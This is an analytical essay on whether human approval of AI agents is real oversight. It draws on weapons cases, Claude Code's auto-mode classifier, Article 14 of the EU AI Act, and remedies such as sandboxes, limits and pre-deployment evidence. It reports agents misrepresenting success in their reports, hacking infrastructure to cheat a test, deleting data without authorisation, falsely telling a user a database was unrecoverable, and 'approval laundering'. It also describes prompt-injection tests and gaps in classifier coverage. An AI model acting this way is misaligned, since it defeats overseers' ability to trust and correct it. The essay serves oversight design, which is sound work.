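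The comparison is fair only if the planted errors are equally hard to spot each time. As software improves, the easy mistakes disappear and the remaining ones are harder to spot, so the catch rate for real errors can fall even if the reviewers are as good as ever. The bank should also test the same recruiters each time, since a few new recruiters could change the average.

For an agent, the organisation should also record how many actions nobody reviews, which permission rules exist and which mode sessions start in. These can change without the organisation deciding to change them. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code made auto mode the starting mode on all plans, so a routine update could change how an organisation oversees its agents unless an administrator had already set the starting mode.

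Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge employees. Monitoring can also defeat its own purpose, because if the bank rewards recruiters for spending 90 seconds on each application, some will leave it open that long without reading it.

### If fewer harms result

This decline may not matter if less harm gets through. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks, so keeping people busy has no value in itself. Anthropic can point to its classifier's much higher catch rate, and to less serious unintended harm in flagged auto mode sessions than in flagged manual-approval sessions.

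For coding agents, this is a strong argument, even if the classifier sometimes fails. In the earlier calculation, a company's agents proposed ten dangerous actions a month, of which people let through 8.6 and the classifier 1.1. Over a year, people would let through about 103 and the classifier about 13. If the classifier were out of service for one month, and the developers had become so careless that they approved everything, the yearly total with the classifier would rise to about 22, still far below 103. The developers had little skill to lose, because they were already missing most of the dangerous actions.

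The result is different where people are good at the task. Suppose there are ten errors a month and a team of specialists catches 80% of them, so 24 get through in a year. An automated check that catches 85% would let through 18. If the check fails for one month and the specialists, out of practice, now catch only 40%, the total rises to 22.5, and three-quarters of the benefit is lost. If it fails for two months, the total is 27, and the organisation would have done better without the automated check. Such failures are a realistic concern. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company may temporarily turn auto mode off, in which case Claude Code starts new sessions in manual mode and users have to review commands again.

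Reducing harm is also not enough when oversight has a purpose besides preventing harm. Under the GDPR, a job applicant may have a right to a decision in which a person was meaningfully involved, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the recruiter.

The evidence that harm has fallen can also go out of date. Anthropic compared the two modes in May and June, when manual approval was still the default. As more users move to auto mode, those who stay with manual approval will probably become less typical, making comparisons between the two groups less informative. An organisation that wants to keep relying on this argument could keep a small, randomly chosen share of its low-risk work under manual approval and compare the results every few months.

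## Where the comparison with weapons fails

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who had only seconds or minutes to decide whether to shoot. Employees overseeing an agent that tidies spreadsheets are in a different position in at least six ways. Most of these differences weaken a lesson from the military cases, and one strengthens it. But none of them holds for every agent, and some don't hold for every weapon.

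### Surroundings that engineers can control

Suchman's own reasoning supports the objection. In Bächle and Bareis, she argues against autonomous weapons on the premise that nobody can specify and stabilise the conditions of combat. Engineers can specify and stabilise much of a software agent's environment by confining it to a sandbox. For example, they can give a coding agent a copy of the project, no internet access and no passwords, so the worst it can do is ruin the copy.

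Software companies can also rehearse an agent's work, which nobody could do for a nuclear attack. A company can give an agent the same task 500 times overnight. If no run does any damage, the true rate of damaging runs is very probably below 0.6%. This weakens Suchman's lesson that somebody must judge each situation as it arises. When the agent works inside a good sandbox, the company can rely on its tests for most actions and have a person look at the result before it leaves the sandbox.

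However, a sandbox controls the agent's surroundings but not how the agent interprets its instructions. An agent that treats files with the same name as duplicates will do so in a sandbox too. It will pass all 500 rehearsals if the test checks only that it deleted the files on its list. The software is then correct in Parnas's sense but not reliable.

The difference largely disappears once an agent reads email or the web. Anyone can email the agent, and a sender who hides instructions in the message for it to follow is an opponent in Suchman's sense, someone who works to defeat the system's assumptions. Isolation can also fail. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while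 trying to cheat on a test.

Some weapons work in fairly simple surroundings. Suchman notes that the UN discussion excludes defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device posing an imminent threat. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over an empty stretch of sea may face fewer surprises than an agent with access to a company's inbox. But the Patriot crews also thought their signal was clear. An assessor learns more from asking what inputs a system is exposed to and what it can affect than from asking whether it is military.

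### Actions that can wait or be undone

Captain Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after he learned of the airliner, whereas an agent that asks for approval on Friday evening can usually wait until Monday. If the user then approves a bad edit, she can often reverse it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

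A low catch rate matters less when people can repair the mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 bad edits a month to shared documents. Approvers who catch 13.6% of them, as in Anthropic's test with planted commands, let about 86 through. If the company instead drops the approvals, and colleagues notice and undo 90 of the edits while the version history still has the old text, 10 remain.

The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it looks. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 tool calls in an afternoon would take one or two irreversible actions. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents routinely read and edit files. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could see only part of the systems its customers had built.

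Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, counted tools instead of calls. Of 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in their least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one of the two checked a sample with an AI's help, only about half the ratings matched, and nearly all the rest were rated harder to undo than in the draft. The counts of tools and calls are compatible, since agents mostly use the harmless tools but often have access to the others.

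Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The table applies these requirements to some common actions.

| Action | Full record of the earlier state? | Can the user restore it alone? | Is the change still unknown to outsiders? |
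|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file with a version history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paying the wrong account | Yes | No, the bank or the recipient has to help | No |
| Deleting the only copy of a database | No | No | Perhaps |
| Emailing a client list to a stranger | Yes | No | No |
| Opening a shared folder to the public for an hour | Yes | Yes | Nobody can be sure |

Only the first action passes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise lists settling a payment and deleting unique data that has no backup as irreversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems can undo effects outside the agent itself.

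Undoing an agent's action can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy erased whatever someone else had written in the meantime. If an agent makes errors in a price list at nine and a colleague adds three products at eleven, a manager who restores the original list at noon also deletes the new products from it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, because reverting a local file does not retract a release.

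Some actions by civilian agents are over before anyone can react. The agent that followed pointers to a developer's original files deleted about 48,000 of them in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Rogers had more than twice as long between learning of the airliner and deciding to fire. Backups can also fail, as in the case described in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

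Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Supervising by interruption is sensible for an hour of programming, but it can't stop a deletion that has already finished.

Many military decisions could wait, though. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was not facing an incoming missile. He probably hurried because the list was long and there was demand for more targets, much as the bank recruiter hurries because there are 300 applications to review. For jobs like these, the lesson about tempo applies in both fields, and the organisation can change the tempo.

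### Reviewers whom outsiders can test

Nobody outside the Israeli army knows what share of Lavender's mistakes its officers caught. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, asks how the United States can govern "inherently opaque algorithms employed in an inherently secretive environment". DiNapoli cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whose book *The Double Black Box* is about the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI.

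Critics of military control therefore have to infer how much an officer catches from the conditions he works under. If he had 20 seconds, they conclude that he cannot have caught much. This inference is reasonable without a measurement, but civilian assessors seldom need it, because they can plant errors and count how many are caught. If a bank's recruiters have 30 seconds per application and still catch 17 of 20 realistic planted errors, that result should outweigh any suspicion that 30 seconds is too short. An army can say that publishing its catch rate would help the enemy, but a bank that has never measured its own has no comparable excuse.

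Companies can be secretive too. ProPublica needed Cigna's internal documents to learn about the 1.2 seconds. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require the bank to keep logs, but not to publish them. Even a company that wants to publish may lack some of the relevant information. Anthropic says it cannot observe whether a person later reviews an action inside a customer's own system, and that privacy constraints prevent it from manually inspecting the data behind its figures.

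Armed forces have sometimes released detailed records, including the altitude Aegis recorded for Flight 655 when the Vincennes fired. By contrast, the public record does not show whether Amazon's agent Kiro asked an engineer before it deleted a live environment. Secrecy also limits only what outsiders know. An army could test its officers with planted errors and keep the results secret, and the officers' decisions might still improve.

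### Users who set the task themselves

A soldier who approves a target did not choose the war, the software or the number of targets, whereas someone who asks an agent to sort her tax receipts chose the task herself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who delegate work to an agent define the task, grant the authority and bear the consequences.

The warnings about authority and blame apply much less to such users. A freelancer can refuse every proposal without annoying a manager. If she deletes her own files after seeing clear evidence that they are not duplicates, it is fair to hold her responsible. She also knows what she wanted, which should help her notice when the agent has misunderstood her.

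But a user who sets the task may also have a reason to approve a bad proposal. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to get money back from a supplier, and it drafts a claim for 40 broken plates when only 25 broke. The owner gains if he approves it and the supplier pays. Many companies stop employees from approving payments they have requested themselves, but an agent's user normally both makes the request and approves the result. Pressure from superiors can make it hard for a soldier to refuse, whereas the shop owner is under no such pressure but may not want to refuse, so the freedom to refuse is a weak safeguard when the harm falls on someone else.

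Having a stake in the outcome also does not make mistakes easy to see. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about ways agents can fail. The failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions from a small group, and the researchers did not test what anyone actually noticed. Still, the result is a bad sign for any arrangement in which the user is the only check. People who had already experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who had not, so new users may have the most trouble noticing failures.

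The difference mostly disappears at work. Priya, the letting company's property manager, did not set the two-day target, gains nothing from a cheap repair and does not live in flat 14. The bank's recruiter did not choose to review 300 applications in an afternoon. Both are in a position more like the soldier's than the freelancer's, so an assessor should check their authority as carefully as an officer's.

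### Why a person should decide at all

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would want a human to decide even if humans made more mistakes. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give a careful version of this view. The two legal scholars assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons can follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. They then reason roughly as follows:

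1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to.
2. A soldier can therefore hold fire for any reason. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks every target that fits its program. Once someone has deployed it, nobody can have a change of heart at the last moment.
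4. Human dignity includes the ability to shape one's own life and the belief that one's fate is still open. Without human choice, soldiers lose the first and their targets lose the second.
5. There are therefore strong grounds for requiring meaningful human control even where it does not reduce harm.

Shany and Shereshevsky base this argument on the soldier's ability to do otherwise, even on a whim. They do not appeal to compassion, because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. They accept that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might justify giving up the human choice, and that their argument would be weaker against a weapon designed to show restraint as a person might. They find more support for a legal requirement in human rights law than in the laws of war, and are unsure whether states will accept it.

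Shany and Shereshevsky hold that the dignity argument requires only a formal ability to choose, so their objection does not directly apply to software that only recommends targets. The officer who checked that each target was male still had that ability. Human control can therefore be nominal and still satisfy the dignity argument. They treat the accuracy of such software, and whether people can verify its output, as separate questions. But requiring only a formal ability weakens the argument in practice, because a target has little hope of mercy from an officer who never looks at anything that might prompt it.

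The argument doesn't apply to most civilian agents. A program that decides which temporary files to delete, for example, wrongs nobody. An opponent of autonomous weapons might reasonably insist on human approval for its own sake, but a civilian assessor shouldn't when only safety is at stake and an automated check protects it better than a person does.

The comparison also fails for rights, particularly the right to contest a decision. A rejected job applicant needs someone who will listen to her and can change the result. That person can help her after the decision is made, but nobody can do the same for someone killed in an air strike. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, people who did not delegate the task must also be able to challenge the result, so a customer should not need access to the software an employee uses to run the agent in order to have a mistake in her file corrected.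 People also need time to bring a challenge, because an appeal does the applicant little good if the employer has already given the job to someone else.

The first step of the dignity argument carries over to some civilian decisions, because many civilian rules also permit harshness without requiring it. Suppose the letting company may end the lease of any tenant who falls two months behind with the rent. In a typical year 40 tenants do, and Priya gives 25 of them more time because they have lost a job or are in hospital. An agent that applies the rule to everyone sends 40 notices, all of them lawful. The company can write exceptions into the agent's instructions, but only for the misfortunes it foresees.

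### Agents that write the case for their own proposals

In one respect, the comparison with weapons makes civilian approval look easier than it is. The Patriot software put a missile symbol on a screen, but it did not give reasons for firing or reassure a lieutenant who had doubts. An AI agent can do both, because it writes the proposal, the explanation, the answers to the user's questions and the final report.

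Users have good reason not to take these accounts at face value. Smyth and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents' final reports are not reliable accounts of what the agents did, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of real sessions. At that rate, a developer who starts ten sessions every working day would encounter about one severe case a week. It makes little difference to her whether the agent in any sense intended to mislead her.

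An agent's misleading account can undermine several safeguards at once. An approver with plenty of time may spend it reading the agent's well-written justification. If she asks whether the agent compared the contents of the files, it can answer yes without having opened them. If she refuses to approve a deletion, the agent can propose it again with more persuasive reasons. A false report can also make a reversible mistake permanent. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database, and a more trusting user might have stopped trying.

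This difference shrinks when the approver has evidence from a source other than the agent. The harness normally records every tool call, so the approver can check whether the agent opened a file it claims to have read. But an approver who receives a log of 200 calls and the agent's five-line summary will probably read only the summary.

This difference may also shrink because military software is changing. Shany and Shereshevsky imagine an intelligence tool that gives a commander the exact location of weapons hidden in a block of flats, with an assurance that there are definitely no civilians inside. The commander then has to decide whether to believe a statement, which is much more like using an AI agent than looking at a radar symbol.

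### Police, borders and general-purpose models

Several important uses of AI fall between warfare and office work. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred still from the shop's camera to his driving licence photo, but he was not the thief. The police also relied on a security contractor, who picked Williams out of a set of photos. She had not witnessed the theft and knew the thief only from the same footage, so her identification was no more independent than the Patriot crew's IFF query.

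The police could not blame time pressure, because the theft had happened more than a year earlier. Williams cannot get back the roughly 30 hours he spent in custody, but unlike the victims of a mistaken strike, he could sue. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

Engineers can control the camera and lighting at a border post's passport gate, so the conditions for matching a face to a passport are more like those on an assembly line than those on a street. A risk score based on someone's travel history lacks this advantage. Border officers also have queues to clear, and a traveller may be on a flight home before anyone hears her objection. The AI Act's military exclusion does not cover ordinary policing or border control, but the Act allows exceptions for both to its rule that two people must confirm a biometric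 match.

The third case is a general-purpose language model that an army uses to summarise intelligence. DiNapoli notes that a US national security memorandum of October 2024 recognised the trend towards general-purpose tools. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a Guardian report from March 2025 that the Israeli military was building a tool like ChatGPT from a vast collection of surveillance data on Palestinians. The table gives a rough judgement of how each case compares.

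| | Police match from a shop camera | Risk score at a border | Model that summarises intelligence for targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers control the surroundings? | No | Only partly | No, and the enemy may plant false information |
| Can the decision wait? | Usually | Not for long | Often |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Only partly, through release and compensation | Only partly, through a later visit | No, if it leads to a strike |
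| Can outsiders test the reviewers? | Sometimes, through the courts | Rarely | Hardly ever |
| Does the approver act under orders? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the person affected contest the decision? | Yes, afterwards | Yes, but often from abroad | Not after a fatal strike |
| Does the system write an account for the approver? | No, it offers a face and perhaps a score | Sometimes | Yes |

The last column is the most worrying, because it combines the secrecy and finality of war with the main weakness of AI agents. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not help much here, because which one applies depends on what the process is taken to include. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is "in the loop" if the process includes steering, but only "on the loop" if it covers just speed and distance. Likewise, an officer who approves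 each strike is in the loop for the strike but may have had no part in the summary that led to it. DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to abandon the phrase "in the loop" and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting.

Such an officer may not believe the summary. Shany and Shereshevsky report an experiment in which national security experts were less likely to begin military action when an AI system had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had. They call the evidence on deference mixed and say researchers have not studied the question thoroughly. An experiment on whether to start military action also reveals little about how an officer judges his fortieth target of the day.

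The same model might also schedule the same army's lorry repairs. Most mistakes would send a lorry to the wrong garage, which a mechanic could correct the next morning. An assessor could treat that arrangement much like the letting company's repairs agent, unless someone later connects the repair schedule to a system that decides which convoys go out.

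## Choosing a remedy when approval is nominal

People can agree that approval is nominal and still disagree about the remedy. Suppose a planted-error test shows that the letting company's managers stop only 3 of 20 bad repairs. From that result, one director could conclude that the managers need more time and the tenants' photos, another that software should check the jobs, and a third that the company should stop using the agent.

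Writers on weapons disagree in much the same way. Bode and Watts want to restore the operator's control, and Suchman wants states to prohibit weapons that select and attack people by themselves. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that if a weapon system works better without a person in the loop, it is very hard to justify keeping one for safety's sake. She worries that "pretend human control" looks like safety and distracts from better solutions. But she accepts that a person should stay wherever that makes the system safer, so part of the disagreement is about whether it does. An organisation can settle that question for its own agent by testing it with and without the person.

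### Better approval gates

The mildest remedy is to keep the human approver and improve the approval process. An organisation can send the approver fewer requests, ask for approval of whole plans, group similar actions into batches or add a second reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can also return an action to the user, who can change its details instead of only accepting or refusing it.

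Reducing the number of requests should come first, because many users have already switched the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action went through automatically. In 31, including a few of the 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough, so better wording could have helped in at most those 31.

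Batching approval requests can make errors easier to see. If an agent prepares 40 supplier payments and asks for approval of each one separately, every payment may look ordinary. In a single list sorted by the change since last month, a payment ten times its usual size would appear at the top. But a batch also lets someone approve 40 bad payments with one click, much as Cigna's doctors could deny 50 claims in ten seconds.

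Adding a second reviewer as poor as the first would still leave most dangerous commands undetected. Two people who each catch 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test, would together catch about 25%, even if their mistakes were independent. Matching the classifier's 89% would take about 15 such reviewers.

Sometimes even a careful reviewer cannot judge a single request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information she needs may not be in the action. Suppose an agent reads the payroll file in the morning to write a report, then asks in the afternoon to email a spreadsheet to a contractor. The email looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the spreadsheet contains salaries. The paper also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the agent executes a different action from the one the user approved. The harness therefore has to tie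 each approval to an exact command.

Davidovic identifies a problem with how developers test a weapon together with its operators. When the operators fail to reach the right outcome, the developers often change the display. Suppose they remove a detail that made operators hesitate but turned out to be irrelevant. The test results improve, but the new display also makes it easier to accept whatever the machine proposes. A company that redesigns its approval screen should test it with planted errors as well as correct proposals, and reject any change that makes people approve more of both.

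Approvals can work better than they did in Anthropic's test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who were asked to approve each of an agent's actions refused 142 of the 238 that went beyond the task (60%). Improving approvals is also the remedy that fits Article 14 most easily, because it keeps a person who can disregard an output and gives her better means of interpreting it. It is a good choice when the test shows that people catch errors once they have time and evidence, but not if they still miss most of them.

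### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while nobody supervises it, because people can exercise that control before launch. The weapon's equipment limits what it can do. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The commander then chooses where and when the weapon operates and what conditions a target must meet.

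Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration, but cannot tell them from bulldozers or large farm vehicles. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are very unlikely to be. She can also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, or load a list of markings that rule out an attack. Wood, borrowing two terms from Sean Welsh, places the commander in the "policy loop", where people set the rules, but outside the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

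Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a decision a person has made. Software that recommends targets can be "will-offloading" if officers defer to it. This upsets the order of Sharkey's scale, since a weapon that attacks unattended (level 5) may be under control when one that waits for approval (level 3) is not. Wood adds the conditions that the commander must be competent and act in good faith, and that the weapon must not keep learning in the field.

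Part of this is widely accepted. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* likewise argues that the limits commanders set can matter more than last-minute interventions, and that operators may have the least control of anyone involved.

Suchman's premise in Bächle and Bareis, that nobody can stabilise the conditions of combat, suggests a reply. Wood's commander assumes that no farmer will be out at night. If a farmer harvests until morning because rain is forecast, the assumption fails and nobody is there to notice. An enemy who guesses the rule can park tanks among tractors. A list of limits does not show when it no longer fits the situation, so somebody still has to judge that on the spot.

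Wood would answer that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and strike, and that a mistaken strike does not prove a lack of control, since someone who throws a grenade cannot control every fragment either. But this answer relies on a rather weak idea of control. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Control in this sense helps establish who is responsible, but an assessor also needs to know whether the use is safe, which requires evidence that the limits suit the place. Wood and Suchman could probably agree about a short task in stable surroundings, but they disagree about whether such a task ever occurs in combat.

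Civilian agents often work in stable surroundings, and restricted permissions and sandboxes limit what they can do. These limits don't weaken as an agent takes more actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents' technical and safety features, reports that Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Its optional sandbox also isolates commands from the network. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright, according to Vorwerck.

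The evidence is less encouraging when ordinary users write the limits. In the experiment on user-authored policies, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions individually. The initial sample had only 16 people in the policy group, so the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points, but the researchers found a similar result after recruiting more. Participants who wrote rules also approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their own rules sent to them for approval. An organisation should therefore have someone with security expertise write the limits, then test them.

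Well-chosen limits on an agent can still miss harm that builds up slowly. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's email and declines low-priority requests. Following its instructions, it declines a student's requests for supervision. Each refusal looks reasonable, but after some months the student has had no supervision. Baum and colleagues propose that people set an agenda of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must call a person, let the agent work, then read the record of what it did and revise the agenda. Even if the leader was not at fault, she owes the student an explanation, because she had the chance to take precautions.

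Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight can satisfy Article 14. In their mapping, the readable record lets a person understand and monitor the system, and the power to revise the agenda and contain the agent lets her override and stop it. Their mapping leaves out awareness of automation bias, a bias that could easily affect someone skimming a log of actions that all comply with her own rules. They acknowledge that documented agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre". A sandbox alone would be harder to defend under Article 14, since it restricts the system without letting anyone understand or correct its output.

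### An automated check

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most individual approvals with a classifier. Combining Anthropic's description with outside tests gives roughly this sequence:

1. The harness applies the user's permission rules first. It sets aside rules so broad that they would allow any code to run.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without reaching the classifier.
3. For other actions, the classifier reads the record of the session and looks for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It also gets some independent facts, such as whether the destination for a piece of code is public.
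4. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. The return to manual approval is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because it depends on the number of blocks, so a classifier that wrongly allowed every action would never trigger it.

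In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for system administration work in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones, partly because 93 of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier did not check. On tasks to clean up old files, the agent often edited the records directly when the usual command was unavailable, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

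The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it checked. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so blocking 30% at random would have worked about as well.

These figures are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's own test. That test used clearly dangerous commands, whereas Ji and colleagues chose actions whose danger depended on what the user meant. A request to delete 214 supposed duplicates is of the second kind. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April, so a new test might well give better results. But *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that a gap in coverage remained in a version from this autumn, in which file operations already allowed in the working folder still skipped the classifier.

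Trajectory Labs ran a more favourable test, commissioned by Anthropic. It hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read, trying each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded on average when the newest Claude models ran with no permission checks. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% with its reviewer switched on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

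A check is more useful when it has access to an action's effects. *Shall We Approve?* uses a harness that undoes a command if the approver blocks it and tells the agent why. This works for changes to files but not for sent emails. By contrast, Claude Code has an automated check that decides whether the agent has reached a goal the user set, without reading files or running commands. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it judges only what Claude has brought into the conversation, so a vague goal such as "Finish the project" can pass just because the agent says it is done.

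Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. A classifier alone cannot satisfy it, because the oversight must be by "natural persons". But the classifier could count as a measure that the provider builds in to help them if a named employee chooses the limits, handles the actions the classifier refers to her, reads a sample of those it allowed, and can change the rules or stop the agent. This arrangement could comply on Baum and colleagues' reading, though no court has decided the point. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a month and she never opens the log, it would be hard to argue that a person is overseeing it.

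### Evidence before use

The remedies so far let the organisation decide whether its own oversight is good enough. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, wants public agencies to prove first that theirs is. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause.

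Green proposes two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and present empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Second, this justification must be open to public review and receive democratic approval before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Suppose a city wants software to flag welfare claims for fraud, with a caseworker reviewing every flag. Before using it, the city would have to hide, say, 20 false flags among real ones and count how many the caseworkers reject. If they reject only 4, the city cannot present their review as a safeguard. It could improve the software or the review and test again, or abandon the plan. At present, critics usually have to show that oversight failed, and by then people have already lost benefits. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes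 Green as saying that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

Some later writers accept Green's evidence but keep a larger role for overseers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials. Baum and colleagues, including Laux, cite Green on how fragile oversight is when people only react to individual outputs. They move much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts.

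Agents change faster than councils can vote on them. If the council approves a system in March and the vendor replaces its model in May, the test results may no longer apply. The approval could name the changes that require a new test, such as a new model or wider permissions. The council's own approval can also become nominal. Councillors who receive a 300-page file the night before a vote, and have never rejected a system, are in much the same position as a recruiter who has 30 seconds per application.

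Green's proposal would require more than Article 14, which requires effective oversight but no published proof of it. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is closer to the proposal because it requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before first using it. Unlike the proposal, it doesn't require evidence that those measures work or a public vote. A private company has no electorate, but a regulator, a works council or a large customer could ask it for the same evidence.

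### Refusing to deploy

An organisation can also decide not to use the system. Baum and colleagues recommend postponing high-risk agents if anticipatory oversight is necessary and nobody can yet meet the conditions for it. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that developers do not yet meet these conditions. The postponement is temporary, and developers can see from the conditions what would have to change.

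Suchman extends control beyond the use of a weapon to the decision to go to war. This control belongs to everyone in whose name the war is fought, and it requires institutions that can hold governments to account for starting one. Operators and commanders cannot provide this control alone, however good their displays are.

Suchman's main case is that of Katharine Gun, whose prosecution the British government dropped in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to put the legal basis of the Iraq war on trial. The invasion had gone ahead despite Gun's leak and protests around the world. The case supports Suchman's claim that control can be missing far above the operator, but it does not provide a mechanism that works. Suchman considers arms control essential but thinks the idea of wars governed by reason and control helps sustain militarism. Green is similarly concerned that an oversight procedure can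 make a government algorithm seem respectable when the agency should not be using it at all.

At the letting company, the directors decide whether to use the repairs agent and they benefit from its savings, while the tenants live with the damp walls. Democratic control could mean giving a tenants' association a vote on whether the agent may decide which repairs are urgent. The AI Act does not go that far. It bans some uses, and Article 14 lets an overseer decline to use a system in a particular case, but employers do not need workers' consent to use a high-risk system.

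Refusal has drawbacks too, because something else has to do the agent's work. Suppose the company's managers leave 12 of every 100 serious leaks for more than a week without the agent, and 7 with it. Dropping the agent would then mean five more leaks in every 100 go unrepaired for that long. The company should compare the agent with what would replace it, and consider a partial refusal, such as letting the agent book appointments but not decide which repairs are urgent.

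### A rule for choosing

Most organisations will need more than one of these remedies. They can choose by answering the following questions in order, separately for each kind of action the agent can take:

1. **Does anyone affected have a right to a person's decision, or to contest the result?** If so, someone with enough time, evidence and authority must make the decision or hear the challenge. An automated check may help her but cannot replace her. If the organisation cannot provide such a person, it should not use the agent for that decision.
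2. **Can the organisation undo the action before anyone else is harmed?** If it can, it should drop individual approvals, confine the agent to a sandbox or narrow permissions, and check the results afterwards.
3. **How much damage could one irreversible action do?** The organisation should remove any such action the task does not need, and cap the size of the others.
4. **What share of errors does each check catch?** For the actions that remain, it should test people, the automated check and both together, and count false alarms as well. Until it has tested a check, it should assume that the check catches nothing.
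5. **Is the remaining harm acceptable?** If it is not, even with the best combination, the organisation should not deploy the agent for that action.

Rights come first because a high catch rate cannot make up for the loss of one. Limits come before reviewers because a limit can make the catch rate much less important. For losses of money, the organisation can calculate the catch rate it needs:

required catch rate = 1 − A ÷ (N × p × h)

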